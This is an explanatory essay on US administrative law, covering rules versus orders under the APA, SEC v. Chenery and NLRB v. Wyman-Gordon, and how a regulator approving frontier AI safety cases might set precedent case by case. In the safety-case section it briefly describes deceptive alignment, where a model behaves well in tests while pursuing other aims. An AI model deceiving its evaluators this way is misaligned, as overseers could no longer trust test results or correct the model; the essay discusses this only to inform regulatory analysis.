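# Agency policymaking through case-by-case adjudication and its use for frontier AI standards

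## Rules, orders and the approval of a frontier AI safety case

Federal agencies in the United States make much of the law that companies must follow. Congress often writes a statute in broad terms and leaves an agency to work out what they require. The agency can write a general rule after publishing a draft and taking public comments. It can also decide a single case, give its reasons, and hold later parties to those reasons as precedent. Lawyers call the second route policymaking by adjudication, and the Supreme Court has allowed it since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1947.

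The difference matters most to people outside the case. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but a company may learn of a standard set in another company's case only after the agency has decided it. If a regulator had to approve the most capable AI models one at a time, its first few approvals might set the terms for every later developer in the same way. No US statute yet requires such approvals, but the law that would govern them is eighty years old and fairly well developed.

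### Rules and orders

That law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946. It sets the default procedures for federal agencies, and most of those procedures depend on whether the agency is making a rule or issuing an order.

Section 551 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines both "rule" and "order". A rule is an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes the agency's organization and procedure. An order is the final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing". Adjudication is the process that produces an order, and it need not resemble a trial. A license is almost any form of permission, including a permit, a certificate, a bank's charter or an "approval". Licensing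 includes granting a license, refusing one and attaching conditions to one.

Adjudication is therefore mostly a leftover category. A federal appeals court described it as "virtually any agency action that is not rulemaking" (quoted in Harrington and Sheffner, 2021, *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service).

The definition is poorly drafted because of the words "or particular". When the Federal Trade Commission orders one company to stop a deceptive practice, it makes a statement of particular applicability and future effect, which is literally a rule under the definition, though nobody reads it that way. Law professor Michael Asimow's *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (2023) uses this example, calls the definitions defective, and cites Antonin Scalia's advice, given before he became a judge, to treat them with "benign disregard".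 Harrington and Sheffner explain that, in practice, courts often ask whether the agency has set general policy for the future or decided a particular party's position based on that party's own facts.

Approvals can be hard to classify as rules or orders, because the definition of a rule also includes the "approval" for the future of such things as rates, corporate reorganizations, facilities and services. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) advised looking at the purpose of the statute and at what the agency has to weigh before it gives approval. It still listed ordinary licensing, such as radio licenses and airman certificates, under adjudication. Asimow likewise treats approvals of new drugs, dams and pipelines as adjudication because the agency is answering one applicant, even though the effects fall on the general public.

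Assume, then, that approving one AI model is an order, though a challenger could dispute this by pointing to the overlap.

### Notice and comment

To make most binding rules, an agency must follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553. According to the National Archives text of the section, the agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice identifies the agency's legal authority and gives either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. Interested persons may then send in data, views and arguments. The agency considers them and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments.

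Agencies may skip the procedure for interpretative rules, general statements of policy, and military and foreign affairs functions, or when they find for good cause that it is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

None of this applies to orders. Section 553 covers rule making, and an order is by definition the product of something other than rule making. The reason for the distinction goes back to two tax disputes in Denver, which Harrington and Sheffner recount. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had assessed a tax on the residents of one district without giving them an oral hearing, and the Supreme Court found a denial of due process. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), two state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, again without a hearing, and the Court found no violation. The difference was that the first tax had fallen on relatively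 few people, each on individual grounds. So a person may have a right to be heard when a decision depends on facts about them, but the public at large has no such right when the government acts on everyone. Since 1946 the public has usually had the chance to comment instead.

A decision about one company can set a precedent for all its competitors, even though they get neither a hearing nor a comment period. Troiano (1975) pointed out in *Rulemaking or Adjudication in Administrative Policy Formation* that Congress had drafted both definitions without allowing for the future effect of agency case law. Troiano added that an agency need not notify outsiders that an adjudication is under way, and that they may intervene only if the agency lets them.

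Courts have mostly accepted this result. In *Neustar v. FCC* (2017), a federal appeals court reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's choice of a company to run the system that lets people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. The court held that an order may affect policy and apply generally in the future without notice and comment. Asimow notes that the court treated the decision as licensing, and that it was mainly a choice between two bidders.

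However, an agency cannot avoid section 553 just by calling something an order. Harrington and Sheffner describe *Yesler Terrace*, a 1994 case about a federal housing department determination that let local housing authorities evict some tenants without an informal grievance hearing. The court treated the determination as a rule because it had no immediate, concrete effect on anyone and applied to a broad class of people not yet identified. The approval of an AI model seems less likely to be treated as a rule, because it immediately changes the position of a named developer.

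### Formal and informal adjudication

Adjudication can be formal or informal. Formal adjudication resembles a civil trial. An administrative law judge presides, the parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the decision must rest on the hearing record. Section 554, in the National Archives text, reserves this procedure for cases in which a statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". It also exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections, which might matter to an AI regulator that relied on test results alone. First-time licenses have fewer protections, because the usual bar on investigators advising the decision-maker does not apply to them.

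All other adjudication is informal, including most approvals. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes informal adjudication in its guide to the statute, *Administrative Procedure Act*, as "by far the most prevalent form of governmental action" and notes that Congress prescribed virtually no procedures for it. Asimow, who uses the term only where no law requires an evidentiary hearing, gives examples ranging from a forest ranger deciding who gets the last campsite to decisions on new drugs and bank charters.

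An applicant has few procedural guarantees. Section 555 of the APA lets interested persons appear before the agency so far as the orderly conduct of business permits, and requires the agency to finish within a reasonable time. Under section 555(e), an agency that denies an application must give prompt notice and, usually, a brief statement of its grounds. The applicant can normally challenge the denial in court, where judges ask whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. Harrington and Sheffner explain that a court cannot impose a procedure on the agency unless the APA, another statute, the agency's own regulations or the Constitution requires it.

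Section 555(e) requires an agency to explain only its refusals. Another statute might require it to explain approvals, and an agency concerned about a possible lawsuit would probably want to do so anyway. This limit is a little odd where precedent is concerned, since the reasons for a first approval are what later applicants would most like to read.

Informal adjudication can also include the public. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, invites comments on pending applications. The approval of a hydropower dam involves public notice, several rounds of public input and an environmental impact statement. Asimow observes that the procedures for land-use approvals of this sort resemble rulemaking more than adjudication. The APA alone would not require similar steps for AI approvals, but Congress could write them into law or the agency could adopt them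 itself.

### What a safety case is

The AI proposals discussed here call for approval of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from a British doctoral training center for safe AI, defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Engineers in other safety-critical fields used safety cases first. Leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have since added them to their safety policies.

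A safety case starts from a main claim about a particular system in a particular setting. A developer might claim that its model, offered through a monitored online service, will not give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, which could be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that safeguards block requests for the rest, and that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or a security audit, and the developer has to state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

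Those connections are often weak. The case study in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Good behavior in tests is poor evidence against deception, because a deceptive model would also behave well in them. A regulator therefore has to judge the safety case's reasoning as well as the number of tests.

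When a regulator approves a safety case, it accepts the case's main claim for that system and that use. Approval doesn't establish that the model is safe everywhere or that the next version will be. But even for this limited approval, the regulator must decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is good enough, and both decisions concern more than one developer.

### An invented example

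Suppose Congress has passed a statute that lets an agency approve a frontier model if its developer shows that the risk of catastrophe is "acceptably low." The statute, the agency and both developers are hypothetical.

Developer A applies with a safety case, and the agency approves it for three reasons:

- Independent testers spent 400 hours on adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model do harmful things.
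- Developer A protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would need to copy, at a named level of security.
- Developer A accepts a duty to halt the model after serious incidents.

Later Developer B applies with 250 hours of independent adversarial testing. The agency refuses and cites its approval of Developer A.

The statute does not specify 400 hours. Developer A may have chosen that number because of its budget or schedule, and the agency may have thought it ample when it gave the first approval. Developer B was not part of that proceeding, so it had no chance to argue that 250 well-chosen hours can reveal more than 400 routine ones. It can argue this in its own case, but it will be arguing against a decision the agency has already made.

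The closest real parallel is probably e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that its sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA extended this regime to e-cigarettes in 2016, which made it illegal to keep selling most of them without authorization, as the Supreme Court explains in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Erika Lietzan, a law professor, describes what followed in The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025). Two vaping companies submitted literature reviews to show the benefits of their flavored products, and the FDA found this support insufficient. The companies objected that the agency had never told them they would need studies comparing flavored products with tobacco-flavored ones. An appeals court sided with them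 in January 2024, but in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that ruling and held that the FDA had discretion to work out what the statute required while evaluating applications.

Lietzan finds the decision legally unremarkable, since the FDA has filled in vague approval standards this way for decades. But she thinks the practice undermines the rule of law, because companies have to piece the standard together from whatever they can learn about individual decisions. Developer B would have even less information than the vaping companies did, because it would have only the approval granted to a competitor. The FDA had published guidance before the vaping companies' applications were due, though it warned that its recommendations were not binding.

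The agency's refusal could mean that it has made a general standard, so that every developer now needs something like 400 hours, or only that it found one application weaker than another. If it has made a standard, there is also the question of whether it may do so by refusing an application.

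## SEC v. Chenery: the power to make policy while deciding a case

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in 1947, in a dispute that also began when an agency refused to approve something. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of stocks and bonds, would not let a company's managers profit from shares they had bought while the SEC was considering their plan to reorganize the company. No statute, regulation or court decision had prohibited the purchases. The case reached the Court twice. The SEC lost in *Chenery I* (1943) and won in *Chenery II* (1947), although it treated the managers the same way both times.

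### The share purchases

Holding companies, which exist to own stock in other companies, controlled many American utilities in the 1930s. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the SEC to simplify these holding companies. A holding company could propose its own reorganization, but the SEC could approve the plan only if it found the plan "fair and equitable" to the people affected. The SEC could also block a new stock issue if its terms would harm investors or consumers.

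Federal Water Service Corporation was one of these companies. The facts here come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Federal owned securities of water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states and one foreign country. Christopher Chenery and Federal's other managers controlled it through a parent company that held all of its Class B common stock. They filed three reorganization plans, the first in November 1937, and each gave the Class B stock a share in the new company. The SEC would not accept this, and the managers withdrew all three. Their fourth plan, filed in March 1940, gave the Class B stock nothing and nearly all of the new company to the holders of preferred stock, a class of shares with first claim on dividends.

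So the managers would lose their stake unless they owned preferred stock. Between November 1937 and June 1940, they paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares, just under 8%, buying through brokers on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become new stock with a book value (its value in the company's accounts) of about $1.16 million, and the managers would have held more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They admitted buying the shares to protect their interests.

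Lawson and Postell (2023) recount in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* that Chenery reported his purchases to the SEC, as the law required, and that another buyer had been threatening his control of the company. The SEC offered to let him sell the shares while keeping control over them, but he refused on his lawyer's advice.

The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. But it concluded that people managing a reorganization owed the stockholders a "duty of fair dealing", which barred them from trading in the company's stock during the reorganization. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan under which the managers had to give up their preferred shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while everyone else's would convert into new stock.

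### The 1943 decision

The managers sued. A federal appeals court set the order aside, and in February 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court also refused to uphold it, by 4 votes to 3.

Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion judged the SEC's decision by the reasons the SEC had given for it. The SEC had said it was only applying principles that courts had already developed for fiduciaries, people who must act for someone else's benefit. But the cases it cited dealt with other matters, such as a scheme to defraud creditors and the duties of trustees who formally held property for others. The SEC conceded that courts did not forbid directors to buy their own company's stock merely because they were directors.

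The SEC's lawyers offered the Court a better reason. They argued that managers control the timing and shape of a reorganization, and that the SEC knew from long experience how much this mattered. Frankfurter agreed that the statute let the SEC act on such considerations, but the SEC had not relied on them in its order. An appeals court may uphold a trial court's correct result for a different reason, because the appeals court could have supplied that reason itself. But it cannot supply a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency. A court must therefore judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave in that order.

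That principle is still good law, and even Lawson and Postell do not dispute it. It also encourages case-by-case policymaking, though probably no one intended this, because an agency that wants to win in court has to write down its real reasons, and later applicants will read those reasons as precedent.

Another passage in the opinion caused more trouble. Frankfurter wrote that the problem would have been "very different" if the SEC had issued a general rule and then applied it to the managers. He deliberately left it unclear whether this meant that the SEC had to write a rule first. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone that January, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation", but he preferred to indicate this "by innuendo rather than explicitly" because he worried that the SEC would take an explicit statement as a hint to issue such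 a rule.

Justice Hugo Black dissented with two colleagues. He saw nothing wrong with making policy one case at a time, since a ruling in a single case was "obviously a general advertisement to the trade". He also pointed out that the SEC could now keep its result and change its wording, and it more or less did.

### The 1947 decision

When the case went back to the SEC, nobody offered new evidence, as the appeals court noted in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946). The reorganized company asked the SEC to let the managers' shares convert like everyone else's, and in February 1945 the SEC refused, this time relying on the statute and its own experience. Managers in this position set the company's dividend and accounting policies, decide when to amend the plan, and may learn early what the SEC thinks of it. If they are also buying stock, they have a reason to keep the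 price low and encourage the public to sell. The SEC thought nobody could realistically prove that such purchases had been fair and harmless, so it denied the profits even to managers who had acted in good faith.

The appeals court reversed the SEC again because it read the 1943 decision as requiring a general rule. In June 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the SEC by 5 votes to 2. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion.

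Murphy began with the SEC's duty to decide the application in front of it. If the SEC thought the proposal failed the statutory test, the lack of a rule on the subject did not justify approving it. On the managers' theory, the SEC could ban such profits in future reorganizations but had to allow theirs, which Murphy thought would "stultify the administrative process".

He did prefer rules. An agency can make law for the future, which a court cannot, so it has less excuse for developing new standards through individual cases. It should fill the gaps in a statute by making rules "as much as possible". But Murphy would not turn this preference into a rigid requirement, and he gave three reasons:

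- A case may raise a problem that the agency could not reasonably have foreseen but still has to solve.
- The agency may have too little experience of a problem to turn its tentative judgment into a fixed rule.
- The problem may be so specialized and variable that no general rule could capture it.

The choice between a general rule and an individual order therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". Later courts have relied on that sentence much more than on the preference for rules.

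A new regulator of frontier AI could probably cite all three reasons for its first few decisions. The second reason would weaken with each application it decided, but Murphy did not say how much experience is enough, or whether a court could ever tell an agency that it had waited too long.

The remaining objection was retroactivity, since the managers had bought their shares years before the SEC announced its standard. Murphy replied that every case deciding a new question has a retroactive effect, whether a court or an agency decides it. A court must weigh the harm of retroactivity against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose or offends legal and equitable principles. If the second harm is greater, the law permits the retroactivity.

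Murphy did little balancing. He wrote only that the dangers of such purchases "may well" outweigh the managers' loss of profits and control. It may have helped that the SEC had imposed no fine and that the managers would get their money back with interest, although he did not base his reasoning on either point. The Court gave more attention to reliance and fines when it returned to the subject in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974).

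Developer B, the second applicant in the invented example, would have a weaker complaint than the managers did, because it might be able to run another 150 hours of tests and apply again. The managers could not go back and decide not to buy.

### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Robert Jackson filed his dissent that October, and Frankfurter joined it. Jackson wrote that he gave up, and he quoted Mark Twain on explanations that make things less clear. The dissent is best remembered for this sarcasm, but it also makes several serious arguments.

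One of Jackson's objections, in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, was that judicial review becomes "a hopeless formality" if an agency can lose, rewrite its explanation and then win. The order, the evidence and the statute had not changed since 1943. But the 1943 opinion, which Jackson had joined, faulted the SEC's reasons and sent the case back for further proceedings, so it had left room for a second attempt.

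Jackson's objection about expertise was stronger. Murphy had repeatedly praised the SEC's experience but also said it had never faced this problem. Jackson wrote that, by this logic, the SEC won because of its "accumulated experience" with a problem entirely new to it. That is slightly unfair, because the SEC knew a lot about reorganizations in general. But Murphy did use the SEC's inexperience to excuse the lack of a rule and its experience to justify deference to the order, and a new agency could easily make both claims in the same case.

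Jackson also thought the majority was inconsistent about whether the standard was new. If the statute already condemned the purchases, the SEC needed no new standard. If it did need one, the agency was taking valuable property from people who had broken no law, while outsiders who had bought the same stock on the same day at the same price could keep theirs.

Jackson's last argument, which seems the most important for anyone who was not a party to the case, was that the SEC had not made a standard. In a note to its 1945 opinion, the SEC had warned that an inflexible rule might be unfair and that special treatment might be inappropriate for incidental purchases. A manager at another company who read the decision still couldn't know whether buying stock was safe. Jackson called this "administrative authoritarianism", a "power to decide without law".

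Later events gave him some support. Lawson and Postell report that the SEC later rejected its own rule and never applied it in another reorganization, though they rely on a claim by the Chenery group that an appeals court noted in 1951. If so, Black's "advertisement to the trade" gave other companies no accurate notice of how the SEC would treat them. The AI equivalent would be an agency that refused Developer B for falling short of 400 hours and then approved a third developer with 200. Today the agency would at least have to explain the difference.

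### Lawson and Postell's case against a free choice

Most lawyers read *Chenery II* to mean that an agency may make policy by rule or by order, as it prefers, unless its statute says otherwise. Gary Lawson, a law professor, and Joseph Postell, a political scientist, argue from both the Constitution and the case itself that this reading goes too far.

The constitutional argument starts from the premise that an executive agency has no lawmaking power except what Congress gives it. Congress can give only powers that it has. It can pass laws that deprive people of liberty or property, but Lawson and Postell argue that these laws must be general and apply only to future conduct. They point to the constitutional bans on bills of attainder, which punish named people, and ex post facto laws, which punish past acts. Congress also has almost no power to decide individual cases. They conclude that Congress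 cannot authorize an agency to invent a standard of conduct in one person's case and use it to take that person's property, so the agency would have to make the rule first.

They concede that the argument is not airtight, that Congress has long passed bills for the benefit of particular people, and that some legislation is retroactive. The argument also concerns what they take to be the Constitution's original meaning, and current doctrine is so far from it that a litigant who made the argument directly would be "quixotic at best". They instead want courts to presume, when a statute is unclear, that the agency may not make law through adjudication.

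The presumption would cover only decisions that deprive someone of life, liberty or property, which excludes most claims for government benefits. It is unclear whether it would cover the refusal of an AI approval. Lawson and Postell object to the Drug Enforcement Administration revoking pharmacies' registrations under a list of "red flags" that it has never published, but those pharmacies already had permission to operate, which a developer applying for the first time would not have.

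Their second argument is that the 1947 decision was narrower than its reputation:

- Only four Justices signed Murphy's opinion, because a fifth agreed with the result alone.
- The opinion says that the choice lies "primarily" with the agency, which is different from "exclusively".
- It states a preference for rules.
- It treats the SEC as carrying out a statutory duty, which would make the order an interpretation of existing law that courts can review.

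The first point is weak because only seven Justices took part, so four were a majority, and the 1943 opinion also had the support of only four. Frankfurter warned Jackson about this in a letter that Lawson and Postell quote. The Court also reaffirmed the principle in 1974.

The Justices' papers don't settle the matter, because most of the striking passages come from Jackson and Frankfurter, who dissented in 1947. Jackson told Black that the SEC had decided the case without regard to what would govern "the same case tomorrow". Both men objected to a blanket ban that first appeared in a single case. Their earlier letters suggest that they would have let the SEC act against these managers without a general rule if it had found that the managers misused their position. In January 1943, Frankfurter (1943) asked Justice Stanley Reed where the SEC had found that the managers profited by taking advantage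 of their position. Jackson told Reed that such a finding would have ended the matter for him.

Murphy's own words count against the last point. He refused to say that the SEC could not use the case for "announcing and applying a new standard of conduct", and announcing a new standard is difficult to read as mere interpretation. Lawson and Postell themselves treat the decision as having allowed new standards in their constitutional argument.

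They are right, however, that the opinion does not give agencies unlimited discretion. The word "primarily" leaves judges some room to object. The Ninth Circuit did so in a few cases in the early 1980s, holding that agencies should have made rules, although Lawson and Postell admit that little came of those decisions. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Brown-Forman* against a standard that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union disputes, had set while deciding a case.

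### Deacon's defense

Law professor Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, argues that critics have misunderstood what they want to abolish. He starts from four features of agency adjudication that the law already accepts:

1. Congress can give an agency cases to decide.
2. The agency has to state its reasons when it decides them.
3. It has to treat similar cases alike or explain why it has not.
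4. The statute and existing rules will sometimes leave the answer open.

An agency that decides cases under these conditions will make policy whether it wants to or not. The SEC had to approve or reject the managers' request. Approval would also have set a precedent that managers elsewhere could buy stock during a reorganization and convert it on equal terms.

Deacon therefore takes a stronger position than the Court did. He thinks that unless the agency's own statute requires a rule, a court should never set aside an order on the ground that the agency should have made its policy by rule. He accepts that rulemaking may often be the better way to make policy, but argues that courts have no workable way to police the agency's choice. Often the agency had no choice, because someone may apply for a permit soon after Congress passes a statute, before the agency could have written any rules. Developer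 A is in roughly this position.

Deacon then tests limits that courts might try to impose, such as a ban on policies that are too general. In *First Bancorporation* (1984), an appeals court set aside a Federal Reserve decision about a type of bank account, partly because the Federal Reserve had not examined the particular bank's accounts closely enough. Deacon replies that the bank's customers may have been just like other banks' customers. If so, the Federal Reserve could have satisfied the court only by making up a narrower reason than its real one. It could perhaps have postponed the case and made a rule, but Deacon cites a federal study of 16 rules that took an average of about four years each.

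Another possible limit would let agencies interpret existing law when deciding a case but not create new policy. Deacon doubts that anyone can draw this line when the statute uses words like "fair and equitable". The same problem would arise with a requirement that risk be "acceptably low".

He does accept that the policy has to fit the statute and the agency's existing regulations, and that the agency has to explain it reasonably. Where the statute leaves the agency a choice, the agency should also explain why it is applying a new policy to the party in front of it instead of making an exception, or why it is imposing a fine instead of ordering the party to change its future conduct. The Constitution may separately require fair notice before an agency punishes past conduct.

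Deacon replies to Jackson that the SEC had to apply some policy to the managers, so the complaint about fairness is really a demand that the new policy favor them. He replies to Lawson and Postell that a precedent is weaker than a statute or a regulation, because an agency can abandon it in the next case if it gives good reasons. He finds it odd that the duties to give reasons and to respect precedent, which restrain agencies, should make their decisions unlawful.

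This is truer of the legal form than of practice, because Developer B might have paid for the extra testing long before the agency agreed to reconsider its 400-hour figure.

### What happens when there is no rule

Lawson and Postell assume for the sake of argument that the SEC could have banned these purchases by rule, and Deacon does not dispute this. Both sides also want some protection against unfair surprise. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a statute is vague and the agency has not yet made a rule. Lawson and Postell think otherwise lawful conduct should keep its usual consequences until a general standard changes them. Deacon responds that the agency still has to decide whether the statutory test is met, and that it makes policy whichever way it decides.

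The better default may depend on the statute. Some laws allow conduct until an agency acts against it, as with the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices. Under such a law, the agency can often wait, write a rule and enforce it afterward. Under a law that requires advance approval, the AI agency would have to find that Developer B's risk was acceptably low before approving its application, even if no rule on testing hours existed. *Chenery* had elements of both, since the managers could buy the shares without permission but needed approval for the plan.

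Deacon's argument is therefore strongest for approvals, including those of frontier AI models. Congress could still require the agency to make rules before it accepted any applications. Deacon's defense of *Chenery II* expressly allows for such a statute, and Lawson and Postell would presumably welcome it.

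## NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon: announcing a standard without applying it

In *Chenery II*, the SEC applied its new standard to the people whose case it was deciding. Nineteen years later, the National Labor Relations Board announced a new standard but spared the companies in front of it because they had relied on its earlier decisions. The Board was arguably kinder than the SEC. When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1969, six of the nine Justices thought the Board had acted unlawfully, but seven voted to enforce its order.

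### Excelsior Underwear

The Board runs the elections in which workers decide whether a union will bargain for them. Before one election, Excelsior Underwear mailed its employees a letter about the bad effects it expected a union to have. The union asked for the employees' names and addresses so it could reply, and the company refused. The union won only 35 of 246 votes, according to Chen's case summary *Excelsior Underwear, Inc*, and then asked the Board to set the election aside.

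The Board heard this case together with a similar one involving another company. Until then it had refused to make employers hand over such lists. In April 1965 it decided that the question was important enough to need outside advice, and it asked groups it had chosen instead of publishing a general invitation. Two national employers' associations and six labor unions took part, according to the transcript of the later Supreme Court oral argument, *National Labor Relations Board vs. Wyman-Gordon Company* (1969).

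The Board issued its decision on February 4, 1966. Once the Board had ordered an election, or approved an agreement to hold one, the employer would have seven days to file the names and addresses of all eligible voters. The Board's regional director would then give the list to every party. If the employer failed to file it and someone objected, the Board would set the election aside. The duty would apply in "all election cases", but only to elections ordered or agreed to more than 30 days after the decision. The Board let the results at Excelsior and the other company stand.

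The unions lost both cases, but the Board announced the standard they had asked for. The office workers' union OPEIU told its members in *NLRB Rules Employers Must Give Unions List of Eligible Workers* (1966) that the decision would be of "major assistance" to organizing drives.

An employer can normally get a court to review an election dispute only by refusing to bargain with the winning union and fighting the resulting charge. The two employers had won their elections, so neither had a union to refuse to bargain with, and neither could challenge the new duty in court.

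### The order to Wyman-Gordon

Another employer therefore had to disobey the requirement. Wyman-Gordon had about 1,750 production and maintenance workers at plants in three Massachusetts communities, and two unions wanted to represent them. In September 1966 the regional director ordered an election and, citing *Excelsior*, told the company to file the list. The company offered names but not addresses.

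The election went ahead without the list. According to the First Circuit's *Wyman-Gordon Company et al., Appellants, v. National Labor Relations Board, Appellee* (1968), 903 employees voted against any union, 555 for the Steelworkers and 226 for the Boilermakers. The regional director threw out the result because the list was missing, ordered a second election and demanded the list again. The company still refused, so the Board issued a subpoena, which a federal district court enforced.

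The appeals court reversed by 2 votes to 1. Chief Judge Bailey Aldrich saw little wrong with the list requirement itself, but he objected that the Board had decided *Excelsior* one way and used the case to make a future rule that pointed the other way. *Chenery II* did not authorize this, because the SEC had decided the managers' case on its new principle. In his view the Board had also "designed its own rulemaking procedure" by consulting some outsiders and delaying the duty by the APA's usual 30 days, but leaving out the rest of the APA's procedure.

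The dissenting judge thought the list requirement was a procedural rule, which the APA exempts from notice and comment. The Supreme Court did not accept that argument. The Board had not relied on it, and had insisted that *Excelsior* was adjudication.

### How the Justices voted

The Justices had two questions to answer, and no opinion won a majority.

| Justices | Did the Board adopt the list requirement lawfully? | Did Wyman-Gordon have to obey the order? |
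|---|---|---|
| Fortas, Warren, Stewart, White | No | Yes |
| Black, Brennan, Marshall | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas, Harlan | No | No |

The Board therefore lost 6 to 3 on its method and won 7 to 2 on its order.

Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the group of four, said that in *Excelsior* the Board had not announced the proposed terms in the Federal Register, given everyone affected a chance to take part, or published the final requirement there. He wrote that an agency could not avoid those steps "by the process of making rules in the course of adjudicatory proceedings". He stressed that the Board had not applied the requirement to the two companies in *Excelsior*, although they were the only employers it could properly command in that case.

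But in Wyman-Gordon's own case, the Board had also ordered the company to file a list. Fortas held that this order was valid even though it cited *Excelsior*. Without the order, the company would have had no duty to file a list, "because no statute and no validly adopted rule required it to do so".

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the Justices that *Excelsior* bound every employer in much the same way as a regulation would, whether or not the Board had ordered that employer to do anything. Fortas disagreed. He wrote that an agency may announce policies in its cases, and that those cases may serve as precedents and indicate what the agency will probably do next, but that policies announced this way are not rules the public must obey "without more".

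Justice Hugo Black thought *Excelsior* was an ordinary adjudication. The unions had asked the Board to set aside two elections, and the Board had to rule on the request. It refused, explaining that employers should provide lists but that these employers had justifiably relied on its past decisions. Black saw the new requirement as part of the explanation for a real decision, and he thought the Board was free under *Chenery II* to make policy that way.

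Justices William Douglas and John Marshall Harlan would have released Wyman-Gordon from the order. Douglas argued that public comment was more than a formality. He noted that when the government proposed rules on where to build freeways, the governor of every state appeared or sent a representative, and the government revised the rules.

The justices split 6 to 3 against the method's legality. That majority view is not strictly a holding, because courts look for a holding in the opinions that support the outcome, and two of the six justices dissented. Judges have still relied on the case. Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Sixth Circuit cited *Wyman-Gordon* in *Brown-Forman*.

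### Why sparing the first party is risky

The APA defines a rule partly by its "future effect", and the list requirement in *Excelsior* had only future effect. The requirement also did not affect the outcome of the case, since Excelsior would have won even if the Board had written that employers never have to provide lists.

If the Board had instead applied the requirement at once and set aside Excelsior's election, the company would have had to go through a second election because of a duty that didn't exist during the first. That would have been harsher, but the new standard would have been the reason for the order, as it was in *Chenery II*. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument, a Justice put this possibility to Wyman-Gordon's lawyer, Quentin Young, who admitted that he would have had "a very much more difficult time".

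An agency that declines, out of fairness, to apply a new standard to the first party is therefore more open to the charge that it skipped notice and comment. Black found this impractical. An agency cannot know whether a new standard should apply immediately until it has heard the whole case. If it then concludes that immediate application would be unfair, it must either start again with a rulemaking or treat the party unfairly to preserve the standard. Courts do not face this choice. Griswold pointed out that the Supreme Court had announced new rules without applying them to the parties before it, and that nobody had accused it of rulemaking.

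Harlan replied that an agency delays a standard only when the standard departs so far from what people expected that applying it at once would be unfair. Those are the changes on which the agency most needs to hear from everyone affected. This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on the APA's badly drafted definitions. The agency would still have to duplicate some work, although it could presumably use the arguments from the first case to draft its proposal.

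The comparison with courts is also weaker than it looks. Leahy (1969), in *Rule-Making and Adjudication in Administrative Policy Making*, a student comment on the decision, noted that agencies have a separate procedure for making general rules and courts do not. The comment also read the APA to mean that an adjudication is valid only to the extent that it produces an order to the parties. On that reading, an agency that wants a new policy to bind only later parties has to make a rule.

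The same problem could arise with frontier AI. Suppose Developer A, the first applicant in the invented example, had done only 250 hours of adversarial testing. The agency approves its model because it had never specified a number of hours, but announces that everyone who applies after next month will need 400. This closely resembles *Excelsior*. In the original example, by contrast, the 400 hours were at least one reason the agency approved the model.

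It may be some time before anyone can challenge such an announcement, because Developer A already has its approval and Developer B has not yet applied. In a 2024 case against Amazon, the Board banned meetings that employers force workers to attend to hear arguments against unions. The NLRB's *Board Rules Captive Audience Meetings Unlawful* explains that the ban applied only to future conduct because employers might have relied on the old law. Amazon challenged the ban in court. Campbell (2026), in *11th Circ. Doubts Amazon's Appeal Of Captive Audience Ban*, reported that the judges at a May 2026 hearing doubted whether Amazon had standing, meaning the right to bring the challenge, because the Board had announced the policy without applying it to the company. If courts take that view, a company may have to break the new standard to test it, as Wyman-Gordon did, and most companies would probably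 comply instead.

### What survives in a later order

Fortas treated the order to Wyman-Gordon as separate from the defective *Excelsior* decision behind it. So the Board could keep requiring lists as long as it ordered each employer to provide one, which it was already doing. Griswold had told the Justices that all the *Excelsior* disputes in the appeals courts began with an order to a particular employer.

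Other employers who had resisted gained nothing. Singleton Packing, a seafood processor in Tampa, had agreed to provide its list only if the Board promised to limit how the union used it. The Fifth Circuit later remarked in *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. Singleton Packing Corp., Respondent* (1969) that the company had made "the wrong guess".

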